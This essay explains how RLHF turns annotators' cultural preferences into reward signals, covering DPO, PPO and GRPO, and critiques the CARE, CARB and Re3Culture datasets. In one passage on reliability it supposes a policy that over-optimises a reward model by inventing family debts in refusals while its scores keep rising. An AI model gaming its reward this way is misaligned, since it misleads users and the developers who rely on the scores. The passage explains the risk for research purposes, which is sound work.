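# Why reliable cultural reward signals are hard to build for reinforcement learning from human feedback

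## What a cultural reward signal is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which answer is better. Few people could write down a rule for a good answer, but most can choose the better of two. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score that a training algorithm then tries to raise. In the basic pipeline described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

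The annotators who choose between answers come from particular cultures. Advice about a wedding gift, a funeral or a family debt can seem sensible to one annotator and insulting to another, and the score reflects the judgment of whoever gave it. A cultural reward signal is any score or preference used in training that is meant to express how well an answer fits a given cultural community, called the target community. The difficulty of building one starts with what the training procedure does to an annotator's judgment.

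### One prompt followed through training

In an invented example, a user writes that a cousin has asked for a loan, the third this year, and wants to know how to refuse. The model has normally already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The language model in training is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Sampling from it twice gives two candidate responses. Response A advises the user to tell the cousin plainly that there will be no more loans, without giving an excuse, since excuses invite bargaining. Response B advises the user to avoid the word "no", mention a commitment the household already has, and offer some other help, perhaps through an aunt who can pass the message on without embarrassing anyone.

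Suppose a prompt asks how to turn down a relative's request. Answer A advises an open refusal, and answer B advises a less direct reply. An annotator may readily choose A where plain speech between relatives counts as respect, or B where an open refusal shames the person who asked, and neither choice is a mistake. The two answers and the record of which one the annotator preferred form a preference pair. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, so the target community could consider both answers poor advice and the pair would look the same in the data.

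A reward model learns from many such pairs to produce one number for a prompt and an answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Suppose that annotators from the community that favours indirect refusals supplied the pairs, and that the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. When another user asks how to turn down a nephew or a former neighbour, the policy more often suggests an indirect refusal, although no annotator saw those prompts. The method is meant to generalize to new prompts in this way, but errors in the signal generalize as readily as good judgments.

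### From a choice to a score

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt *x* and a score function *r*, the probability that an annotator prefers B to A is

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives B a probability of about 0.73. Only the difference matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and nobody can read it as a grade for cultural fit or set it against the score of an answer about wedding toasts.

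To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average over all preference pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the answer the annotator chose and *y_l* the one the annotator rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above its rival and large when the order is wrong. For the loan prompt it is 0.31 if the annotator chose B and 1.31 if the annotator chose A.

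Now suppose that 100 members of one community compare A and B, and 73 choose B. The loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by almost exactly 1, whether the other 27 are careless, all under thirty, or all from the same province. Lambert makes the general point that modelling preferences compresses something with many dimensions into a single scale, and that this kind of averaging can make a minority's view disappear.

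### From a score to a changed policy

Raising the score without limit would be a mistake, because the reward model is only an approximation, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for change:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the answers that the policy π produces. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference policy, normally the model after SFT. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety when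 the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by *Z(x)* so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives A 75% and B 25%. With β at 1, B rises to 48%. With β at 0.5 it reaches 71%, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99.9%. The reward model is the same in every case, and it implies that about 27% of annotators would choose A. How much of that disagreement remains in the policy depends on β, which developers seldom choose with culture in mind.

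The effect of a reward signal also depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives a customary form of refusal a probability of one in a million, the refusal's reward must be about 14 times β higher than that of an answer the model already gives nearly every time for the two to become equally likely. Even a good signal may therefore do little for customs that the model's answers rarely reflect before training.

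Nobody can compute the solution directly, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer. DPO, PPO and GRPO approach it in different ways.

**Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution so that the reward stands alone on one side, as β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z(x)*, and put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because *Z(x)* depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the preference pairs:

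$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. The ratio of new to old probability acts as an implied reward. If training has raised B from 25% to 40% and lowered A from 75% to 60%, then with β at 1 the implied probability that an annotator prefers B has gone from 0.5 to 0.67. Pairs that the implied reward still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. DPO works from a fixed set of pairs and generates no answers while it runs. Ideally the answers in those pairs came from the reference policy. When they came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers to narrow the gap.

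**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** trains the policy on its own fresh answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for general reinforcement learning and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to language, each round runs as follows. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A value model estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onward. The advantage *Â* is the amount by which the result beats that expectation, and training makes a token (a word or piece of a word) more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The objective for each token is

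$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With ε at 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing from raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth in one round. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all. For language models, developers also subtract the KL penalty from the reward, token by token.

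The value model takes a lot of compute because it is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. It is also hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the advantage of answer *i* is

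$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The update keeps PPO's clipping and places the KL penalty directly in the loss. Four answers to the loan prompt with scores of 1.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so their advantages are about 1.5, −0.7, 0.2 and −1.1. Comparing answers only within a prompt suits a Bradley–Terry reward model because its scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts.

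Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between scores. Scores of 0.512, 0.502, 0.506 and 0.500 are nearly equal, but they give exactly the same four advantages as scores much further apart with the same relative spacing. Lambert describes this bias for questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, along with a proposed variant that omits the division. On a cultural prompt where every candidate is about equally acceptable, GRPO could make a full-sized update based on noise.

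The methods therefore ask for different things:

| Method | What developers collect beforehand | Answers generated during training | Models in use during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | None | Policy |
| DPO | Preference pairs | None | Policy, reference policy |
| PPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, and prompts | Fresh answers from the policy | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value model |
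| GRPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, and prompts | A group per prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) | Policy, reference policy, reward model |

In this setting, DPO, PPO and GRPO all draw on the same human comparisons, so a flaw in those comparisons reaches the policy with any of the three. *DeepSeekMath* found that training on fresh answers worked better than training on stored ones, most clearly late in training. But its evidence comes from mathematics, and researchers have done little to compare the optimisers on culture.

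### Knowledge, norms and values

Researchers use "cultural alignment" for at least three abilities. The first is knowing facts about a culture, such as the name of a dish, the date of a festival or the meaning of a proverb. The second is following the culture's norms, the shared expectations about how to behave, such as whether one can refuse an older relative outright. The third is giving answers that reflect the values of the community's members, such as how far duty to relatives outranks the security of one's own household. The loan prompt draws on all three, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could explain accurately that open refusals cause shame in a given community and then draft an open refusal for a user from that community who asks for help.

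Existing datasets categorize cultural material differently. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture with ratings by native speakers. It sorts the questions into cultural entities, opinions, social norms, commonsense and literacy (language, proverbs and slang). Entities and literacy are mostly knowledge. Commonsense, defined there as daily phenomena that locals may take for granted, is somewhere between knowledge and norms. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark with separate domains for commonsense knowledge, values, safety and linguistics. Its values questions come from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey.

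Knowledge questions usually have answers that someone can check. If two annotators disagree about the date of a festival, a reference work can settle it or show that the date varies by region. Questions about norms are harder to settle. A careful survey could establish what most people in a community expect, but the expectation shifts with age, class, region and the closeness of the relationship. Knowing what is usual also does not settle what to advise a user who may have good reasons to break with custom. For values, a survey returns a distribution. If 60% of respondents put family duty first, the other 40% are not wrong, and no single answer to the user is correct in the way a date is.

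This may help explain a result from CARB. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined by domain did consistently well on safety and worst on values, with large differences between cultures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assessing subjective values. Weak reward models would produce such a result, but so would test items that mark one answer as right when members of the community disagree.

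The distinction matters for training because a reward model gives the same kind of output in every case. Guo and colleagues asked annotators to rate answers in all their categories from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. A low rating may mean that the answer contains an error about a dish, or that it would offend an older relative. After the ratings are converted into preference pairs, developers can't tell these problems apart unless they keep the category labels and report results for each category.

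### A shared language is not a shared culture

Language is a convenient but imprecise proxy for culture. It is convenient because text comes labelled by language and annotators are easy to recruit by language. Zhang and colleagues say CARB covers ten distinct cultures, but they label their main results by language, including Spanish, German, Thai, Arabic and English. Spanish speakers in Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles may well disagree about whether to lend a cousin money, and a single Spanish score can't show those differences. Members of one community may also write to a chatbot in two or three languages, including English, and expect advice that fits the same family each time.

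Guo and colleagues found that models generally answered culture-specific questions better in the native language than in English, though the gap was smaller for commonsense questions. They suggest this is because locals often leave everyday habits unstated, while foreign-language sources spell them out because outsiders ask about them. But they also cite several earlier studies in which models favoured answers associated with Western culture even when the prompt was in another language. A model can therefore give advice in fluent Arabic that few Arabic speakers would give, and a reward model that gives credit for the Arabic will not detect the problem.

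### What "reliable" has to mean

A cultural reward signal can fail in ways that call for different checks, and passing one check is weak evidence about the others.

The signal has to measure the intended thing, which for the loan prompt is whether members of the target community would find the advice fitting. A reward model could order most test pairs correctly by giving higher scores to answers that name the country or are in its language, if such answers happened to win often in the training data. Surface properties that change the score but have no bearing on cultural fit are called spurious features. Zhang and colleagues report that these features influenced most of the reward models they analysed more than the cultural content did. A direct test is to change the surface features and leave the advice alone. If deleting the country's name from response B lowers its score sharply, the score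 depended on the name rather than on the advice about how to refuse a cousin.

A cultural reward signal also has to repeat with other annotators from the same community. Guo and colleagues checked this by having additional native speakers rate a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of ratings. The annotators don't have to be unanimous. If one panel splits 60 to 40 in favour of B and a new panel splits the same way, the signal has repeated. If the new panel splits 30 to 70, the original score described only a handful of people. Lambert adds that preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, so the same annotator may not give the same ratings twice. A stable result also doesn't prove that the signal measures the right thing, because annotators may all favour an answer for its length rather than its good manners.

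Finally, the signal has to remain reliable when developers optimise a policy against it. A reward model learns from the answers that annotators saw, but training then favours whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any of those. Suppose indirect refusals won most comparisons and many of them mentioned a prior commitment. With enough optimisation, the policy might invent a family debt in every refusal, and its scores might keep rising long after people in the community had begun to find the advice absurd. Measuring accuracy on stored pairs cannot detect this, because the stored pairs contain no such answers. Zhang and colleagues also used reward models to select the best of 16 answers and, in a separate experiment, to train policies with GRPO. They tested the results on cultural benchmarks, but they describe those benchmarks as centred on knowledge, so norms and values remain largely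 unexamined.

The KL penalty slows this drift but does not correct the scores. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and proposes retraining it on the policy's new answers, with 10% of the older data mixed in. This is easy in mathematics, where a rule can check and label each new answer. No such rule exists for the cousin's loan, so annotators have to label new answers each time the reward model is retrained.

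## The CARE dataset as a worked case, from questions to trained model

Few existing datasets are suited to cultural preference training. When Guo and colleagues built CARE, they compared 20 other datasets and found human preferences in only two, neither of which combined several languages with questions chosen for their cultural content. CARE has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 rated answers. Guo and colleagues also trained four language models on the ratings and tested them, so their work covers the whole process from questions to test results.

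### Where the questions came from

Guo and colleagues began their search with Aya, a large multilingual collection of questions and answers by native speakers. Many of the questions were generic, such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?", so they read through the items and removed these. They kept 457 of 14,210 items in Arabic (about 3%), compared with 27% in Chinese and 18% in Japanese. Because so few Arabic items remained, they also screened part of CIDAR, a dataset of instructions in Arabic. They then turned to four English-language collections of cultural facts (CultureBank, CulturalBench, GeoMLAMA and FORK), which cover many regions but have few items for any one culture.

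| Source | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, items kept | 1,324 of 4,909 | 457 of 14,210 | 600 of 3,264 |
| CIDAR, items kept | – | 162 of about 2,000 | – |
| Four collections of cultural facts | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| Newly written questions | 190 | 196 | 260 |

(These counts add up to 3,360, somewhat short of the stated total. The counts by category do add up to 3,490.)

Most items from the four collections were multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, so Guo and colleagues rewrote the answers as free text and added explanations. They also translated the items by hand and removed stereotypes and overgeneralisations. They object, for example, to the claim in existing data that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish.

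Even then the collection had little on social norms and everyday commonsense. Guo and colleagues therefore asked native speakers who were studying abroad to search Reddit, Zhihu, RedNote and similar sites for posts, using terms such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad", and to write new questions inspired by what they found. This is a clever way to find habits that nobody mentions at home, but it favors customs that differ between countries, because those are what posts about culture shock describe. A custom that families within one country disagree about, such as how to refuse a relative who keeps asking for loans, comes up only if the person posting noticed that people abroad handle it differently.

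About 60% of the questions in the finished dataset are knowledge questions, with 1,458 on cultural entities and 623 on literacy. The rest cover opinions (538), social norms (457) and commonsense (414).

### Nine answers to each question

Guo and colleagues asked nine models every question without giving them worked examples. Five were large: GPT-4o, Llama3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma2-27B and Mistral-Large. The other four, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B, were smaller models from four of those families. The number before "B" is the approximate size in billions of parameters. Using several model families gives annotators more varied responses than sampling one model repeatedly would, although all nine models could still miss the same things.

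Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers ranked the answers from most to least culturally appropriate and rated each from 1 to 10. The same people had filtered the existing datasets and searched for new material, so a handful of annotators decided both which questions counted as cultural and which answers counted as good. The workload was also heavy. At nine answers each, the Chinese training and test questions come to roughly 15,000 ratings from two people.

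As a check, Guo and colleagues recruited four more Chinese speakers, one more Arabic speaker and four more Japanese speakers, none of whom had helped to build the dataset. Each rated the answers to 75 questions, 15 from each category. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.92 for Japanese and 0.86 for Arabic, though the Arabic figure depends on a single additional person. These values are very high for a matter of taste, probably in part because the nine models differed widely in quality.

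### From ratings to preference pairs

Guo and colleagues trained on only the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the nine answers to each question. This gave them one preference pair per question out of a possible 36. After setting aside the test questions, they had 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions to train on, some of them about other cultures, such as American or German.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-rated answers makes the labels more dependable, since two annotators are unlikely to reverse a 9 and a 2, but it leaves out the close calls. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether 40 yuan is a bad amount to put in a red envelope, the customary wrapping for a gift of money. Before training, Llama3.1-8B answered that it was not necessarily bad, since money is hard currency. After training, it answered that 40 may be unsuitable because the number four sounds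 like the word for death. Training on a pair of answers like these teaches the policy to mention the superstition. Two answers that both mention it, but differ in how seriously a guest should take it, would probably never be paired, because neither would be the worst of the nine.

Guo and colleagues compared three training algorithms. DPO learns from the pairs as described earlier. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) treats each answer separately as desirable or undesirable. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) uses no reference policy and takes the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its implied reward. The three performed about equally well, and most of the reported results use DPO. This is limited evidence about optimisers in general, because all three learn from the same stored answers, none trains a separate reward model, and the comparison did not include PPO or GRPO.

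The stored answers also depart from the ideal case for DPO, in which both answers come from the reference policy. They came from nine models, so the model in training had probably written neither answer in a typical pair. The whole exercise took little computing power, however. Guo and colleagues chose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that training would fit on eight Nvidia A40 graphics processors, which a university group can afford.

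### Scores before and after training

The test set has 150 questions for each culture, 30 per category. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote a rationale and then scored from 1 to 10 how well the answer matched a human reference answer. The average scores before and after DPO training were as follows.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
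| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, which is encouraging for such a small dataset, but most of the gains are modest and some may be noise. If we assume that the change in score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 150 questions would have a standard error of about 0.16. The Japanese gains of 0.19 for Gemma and Qwen would be barely larger than that. For a single category, with 30 questions, the standard error would be about 0.37.

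More training questions did not reliably lead to larger gains. Averaged over the four models, the Arabic scores rose by 0.45 and the Chinese scores by 0.48, although the Chinese training set was more than twice the size of the Arabic one. The Japanese scores rose by only 0.22, although the Japanese training set was slightly larger than the Arabic one.

In the abstract published in November 2025, Guo and colleagues conclude that models with stronger initial cultural performance benefit more from training. The table supports this only in part. Mistral-7B started low in all three cultures, and its scores hardly changed. But Llama3.1-8B started almost as low in Chinese and made the largest gain, 1.10 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the best starting score in Chinese, gained 0.33. Across the twelve combinations of model and culture, the correlation between starting score and gain is about 0.1. A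 model that starts at 7.28 has less room to improve, but Llama's gain in Chinese is also the largest as a share of the points remaining to 10.

A better account may be that preference training brings out knowledge a model already has, and that the starting score is a poor measure of that knowledge. The test questions differ from the training questions, and training a model on the fact that 40 is an unlucky sum does not teach it what a Lebanese proverb about hot bread means. If the training mainly changed how models use the knowledge they have, the categories that depend on particular facts should gain least, and they do. Averaged over all the models and cultures, commonsense rose by 0.58 points, opinions by 0.51 and social norms by 0.38, against 0.29 for entities and 0.17 for literacy. Entities gained little even though that category had the most questions. If so, Llama had more knowledge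 of China than its first answers showed, and Mistral had little to bring out. Mistral's Chinese scores for entities and literacy fell by 0.60 and 0.23. This explanation is still a guess, because a model could also improve on the open-ended categories just by writing fuller answers.

### Less data, other data

Guo and colleagues report that a quarter of CARE is enough for a "74% improvement", and that scores continue to rise up to the full dataset. No score in the before-and-after results rises by anything close to 74%, even within a single category, so the figure more plausibly means that a quarter of the data produced 74% of the full gain. If so, most of the gain came from about 730 questions, and a group with a small budget might do better to move on to another community than to finish a large set for the first.

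Guo and colleagues also trained models on translations of OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, two synthetic English preference datasets about truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They report that models trained on CARE did better with between a third and a seventeenth as many examples. That range holds for Arabic, where CARE had 644 pairs and the translated sets had 2,000 and 2,100, and for Japanese, where CARE had 757 and one translated set had 12,900. In Chinese the datasets were nearly the same size, with 1,513 pairs in CARE and 1,700 and 2,000 in the translated sets.

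I would not read this as proof that native annotators were the decisive ingredient, and neither does the design allow it.

CARE differs from the generic sets in its subject matter, in who judged the answers, and in whether the text was translated from English. To isolate the annotators' effect, one would have an AI judge or people from elsewhere rate the same nine answers to the same questions, and train on those ratings instead.

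In a further experiment, mixing questions about foreign cultures with questions about the local one raised scores on the local culture from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. Contrast with other cultures may help a model learn what is particular to one, though additional examples of any kind could have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues also report gains on two outside benchmarks: BLEnD, which covers everyday matters such as food, family and holidays, and INCLUDE, which draws on general knowledge and professional examinations. These gains make it less likely that the models had merely adapted to CARE's style of question.

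### What the judge measured

Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's scores and those of native annotators. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish a poor answer from an excellent one. It is weaker evidence that a difference of 0.3 points between two versions of the same model reflects a difference in quality, because a judge's scores can correlate closely with people's over the whole scale and still slightly but consistently favor a certain style.

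GPT-4o's grades may partly reflect style, because GPT-4o was also one of the nine models whose answers the annotators rated. If its answers often ranked highest, training pushed the smaller models towards writing like GPT-4o, which then graded the results. Having a new panel of native speakers compare pre- and post-training answers to a few hundred questions, without knowing which was which, would settle the matter.

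Relying on a reference answer is a more serious limitation where people disagree. One good reference is usually enough for the meaning of a proverb. But in the case of the cousin's loan, a frank answer would lose points if the reference recommended an indirect refusal, even if a quarter of the community preferred frankness. CARE has few such cases. Its opinion questions ask for a subjective interpretation of a cultural entity, and none of its five categories is reserved for contested values such as the duties of children to parents or the place of religion in public life. The gains in the table are therefore evidence about knowledge and widely shared custom, but provide little evidence about values.

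### Whose culture the ratings represent

Guo and colleagues argue that searching online platforms let them capture community knowledge beyond their own annotators. This is true of the questions, but the ratings still came from those annotators. The people who wrote the new questions were international college students, who are likely to be younger, more educated and more used to foreign habits than most of their compatriots. They may notice customs that others overlook, but may also be more forgiving of an answer that would sound foreign to their grandparents.

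The problem is worst for Arabic, where three people, counting the one who joined for the agreement check, represent some twenty countries. The hot-bread proverb, for example, is specifically Lebanese. Guo and colleagues labeled each question by geographic scope, from part of one country to the whole world, so other researchers can pick out the regional ones. But with so few Arab raters, they cannot tell from the ratings whether people in Casablanca and Beirut would have chosen different answers.

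## Deciding whose judgments to collect and about what

The CARE annotators had to judge how culturally appropriate an answer was, which a careful person could do in several ways. When rating answers about the cousin's loan, a Lebanese student might give the highest score to the advice she would follow herself or to the advice her aunts would approve of. She might mark an answer down because it slights a relative or because it rambles. Developers can't tell which of these she did from her ratings alone, so they have to decide in advance whose view they want, on what matters and in what form.

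The fullest evidence on these choices comes from Re3Culture, a dataset that Yao, Hwang and colleagues present in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026). They define the goal as matching the distribution of a community's value-based judgments in culturally sensitive situations, so if a community splits 60 to 40 over how to refuse the cousin, the target is that same split.

### How Re3Culture works

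The paper's table of dataset sizes lists 924 participants: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore. The abstract gives the total as more than 700. All 924 filled in questionnaires, but the averages per participant imply that only about 504 did the longer tasks on concrete situations.

Yao and colleagues screened candidates on nationality, ethnicity, place and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture they identified with, and accepted those whose answers, taken together, pointed to a lasting tie to the culture. They then spread the sample across age, gender and whatever else seemed to matter locally: five regions in China, big cities and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnicity in Singapore. They do not claim that the sample represents national populations. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language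 models, which probably excluded some of the older and rural people whose views on family debt would differ most from a student's.

Each participant completed two standard questionnaires. The Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ) has 21 items and measures the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including conformity, security and self-direction. The other measures Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as individualism versus collectivism. For the longer tasks, participants chose a topic, wrote three to five principles of conduct for it and picked a question to answer. They ranked the values relevant to the question, wrote an answer that followed the ranking, and listed responses to avoid. They did this once for their personal view and once for what they believed their community expects. These tasks produced 21,631 principles and 6,402 annotated situations.

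The questions came from chat logs and existing datasets. GPT-5.2 screened them for realism and for whether the answer depended on values. Another filter kept a question only if language models playing members of different cultures answered it differently. Participants then worked only on questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, cultural distinctiveness and plausibility. Community members could therefore choose only among questions that had passed the filters. If the language models' answers didn't reflect a way in which a community differs from others, the filters could remove a question about that difference before any member of the community saw it.

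### Who speaks for the community

Yao and colleagues scored the PVQ answers from 0 to 5 and subtracted each person's own average so that the scores showed relative priorities. They then compared two groups by taking the mean difference between them over the ten values. Demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on this measure and whole cultures by 0.354, so two age groups or regions in one country can be nearly as far apart as two of the countries.

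Part of the 0.306 is probably noise, because the subgroups are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 (an assumed figure), two groups of 30 people with identical true values would still differ by about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.07 for two groups of 200. Noise does not explain all of it, since random subsets of a community resembled the full sample more closely than demographic subgroups did. The four countries are all Asian, and three share a Confucian inheritance, as Yao and colleagues note, so the distance between cultures might be larger in a sample that included Nigeria or Brazil.

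Even with these discounts, the result tells against relying on one easily reached group, such as the international students who wrote CARE's new questions.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Few projects screen for membership this carefully. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that 37 used geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. Of the 57 papers that *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) examined, 36% relied on nationality, and 28% described their proxy as too coarse to capture variation within the group.

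Anthropologists have long objected to treating borders as cultural boundaries, and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) applies this objection to language model benchmarks. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, while LLM-GLOBE equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that language, region, nationality and demographic group capture different aspects of culture and are not equivalent.

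The case for using country is stronger than this criticism suggests. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared real World Values Survey answers from groups that differed in only one attribute, such as groups with the same gender, age, education and income but from different countries. Changing the country shifted the distribution of answers more than changing any other attribute. The paper measures this with Cliff's delta, the chance that a country difference is the larger of the two minus the chance that it is the smaller. The deltas range from 0.65 for education to 0.85 for gender. Ignoring ties, a country difference exceeded an education difference about 82% of the time and a gender difference about 92% of the time.

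European data give a more mixed picture. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how closely the survey answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries matched those of ten language models. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely people matched, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 social and demographic attributes explained together. The gap between Bulgaria and Sweden was wider than any gap within a single attribute, including religion, and reweighting the samples to give every country the same social make-up hardly reduced the differences between countries. But when they kept only the items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), country explained much less for most of the models, and much less than the social attributes did. Their measure is also indirect, because people in two countries can be equally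 far from a model's answers in opposite directions.

Social scientists also disagree about this. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defended nations in 2021 as powerful cultural units. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each side measures. Country can be the best single predictor of a person's answers and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The kind of question also matters. Broad survey items touch on politics and public debate, which differ between countries, whereas the PVQ asks about general priorities, which people of similar age or religion may share across borders. Re3Culture's figures of 0.306 and 0.354 come from a version of the PVQ, the kind of questionnaire on which country mattered least in Europe. The gap between cultures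 might well have been wider on questions about topics such as gay marriage or the courts.

It is therefore reasonable to recruit people by country, but country is a poor guide to what they will think. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly treats such proxies as giving only a partial view of a culture. Developers can recruit by country and record each person's age, region, religion and ethnicity with their answers, as Re3Culture does with most of these, to check later whether the groups differ. Yao and colleagues defend the community as a middle level between one standard for everybody and a separate profile for every user, which would need a lot of data on each person. They would use community data as a first guess about a user and drop it when the user's own stated values differ.

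### One's own view or the community's

People can report what they think, or what they believe others around them expect. Yao and colleagues collected both kinds of answer from the same participants and found the profiles similar but distinct. One participant from Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Speaking for the community, the participant ranked modesty and restraint in public first, ahead of rewarding competence. The participant's personal answer put competence first and left out modesty, and the participant added that nobody should ever be forced into the background.

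Whether to use reports of personal values or of perceived community expectations depends on the prompt. How the cousin's household will take an open refusal depends on shared expectations, so a user who asks for help with the wording needs to know them. Whether to refuse at all is closer to a question of personal values, and members of a community may privately feel freer to refuse than they assume others do. Yao and colleagues point out that perceived expectations are efficient to collect but can overweight highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. Language models asked to play community members matched the perceived profiles more closely than the personal ones, which fits the idea that public text reflects the official version of a culture.

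Most existing datasets do not specify which perspective annotators should take. Suppose that 70% of a community privately favours a frank refusal, while nearly everyone believes that others expect an indirect one. Annotators told to choose the "appropriate" answer would split according to how they interpreted the word, and developers might mistake the ambiguous instruction's effect for a cultural divide. A sentence in the guidelines specifying the perspective would prevent this. Collecting both personal preferences and beliefs about others' expectations, as Re3Culture does, would show where the two differ.

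### General values or particular situations

Questionnaires are a cheap way to measure a community's values and compare them across countries, but the answers barely predict how people rank those values when they face a specific question. Re3Culture allows a direct test of this. Suppose a participant's PVQ answers put security above self-direction, and she later draws on both values in answering a question about a job offer. The questionnaire's prediction is correct if she again ranks security higher. Over all such pairs, the accuracy was about 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. Predictions based on the PVQ answers of people with very different profiles were even less accurate, so a person's own answers do carry some information, but not enough to determine what advice to give.

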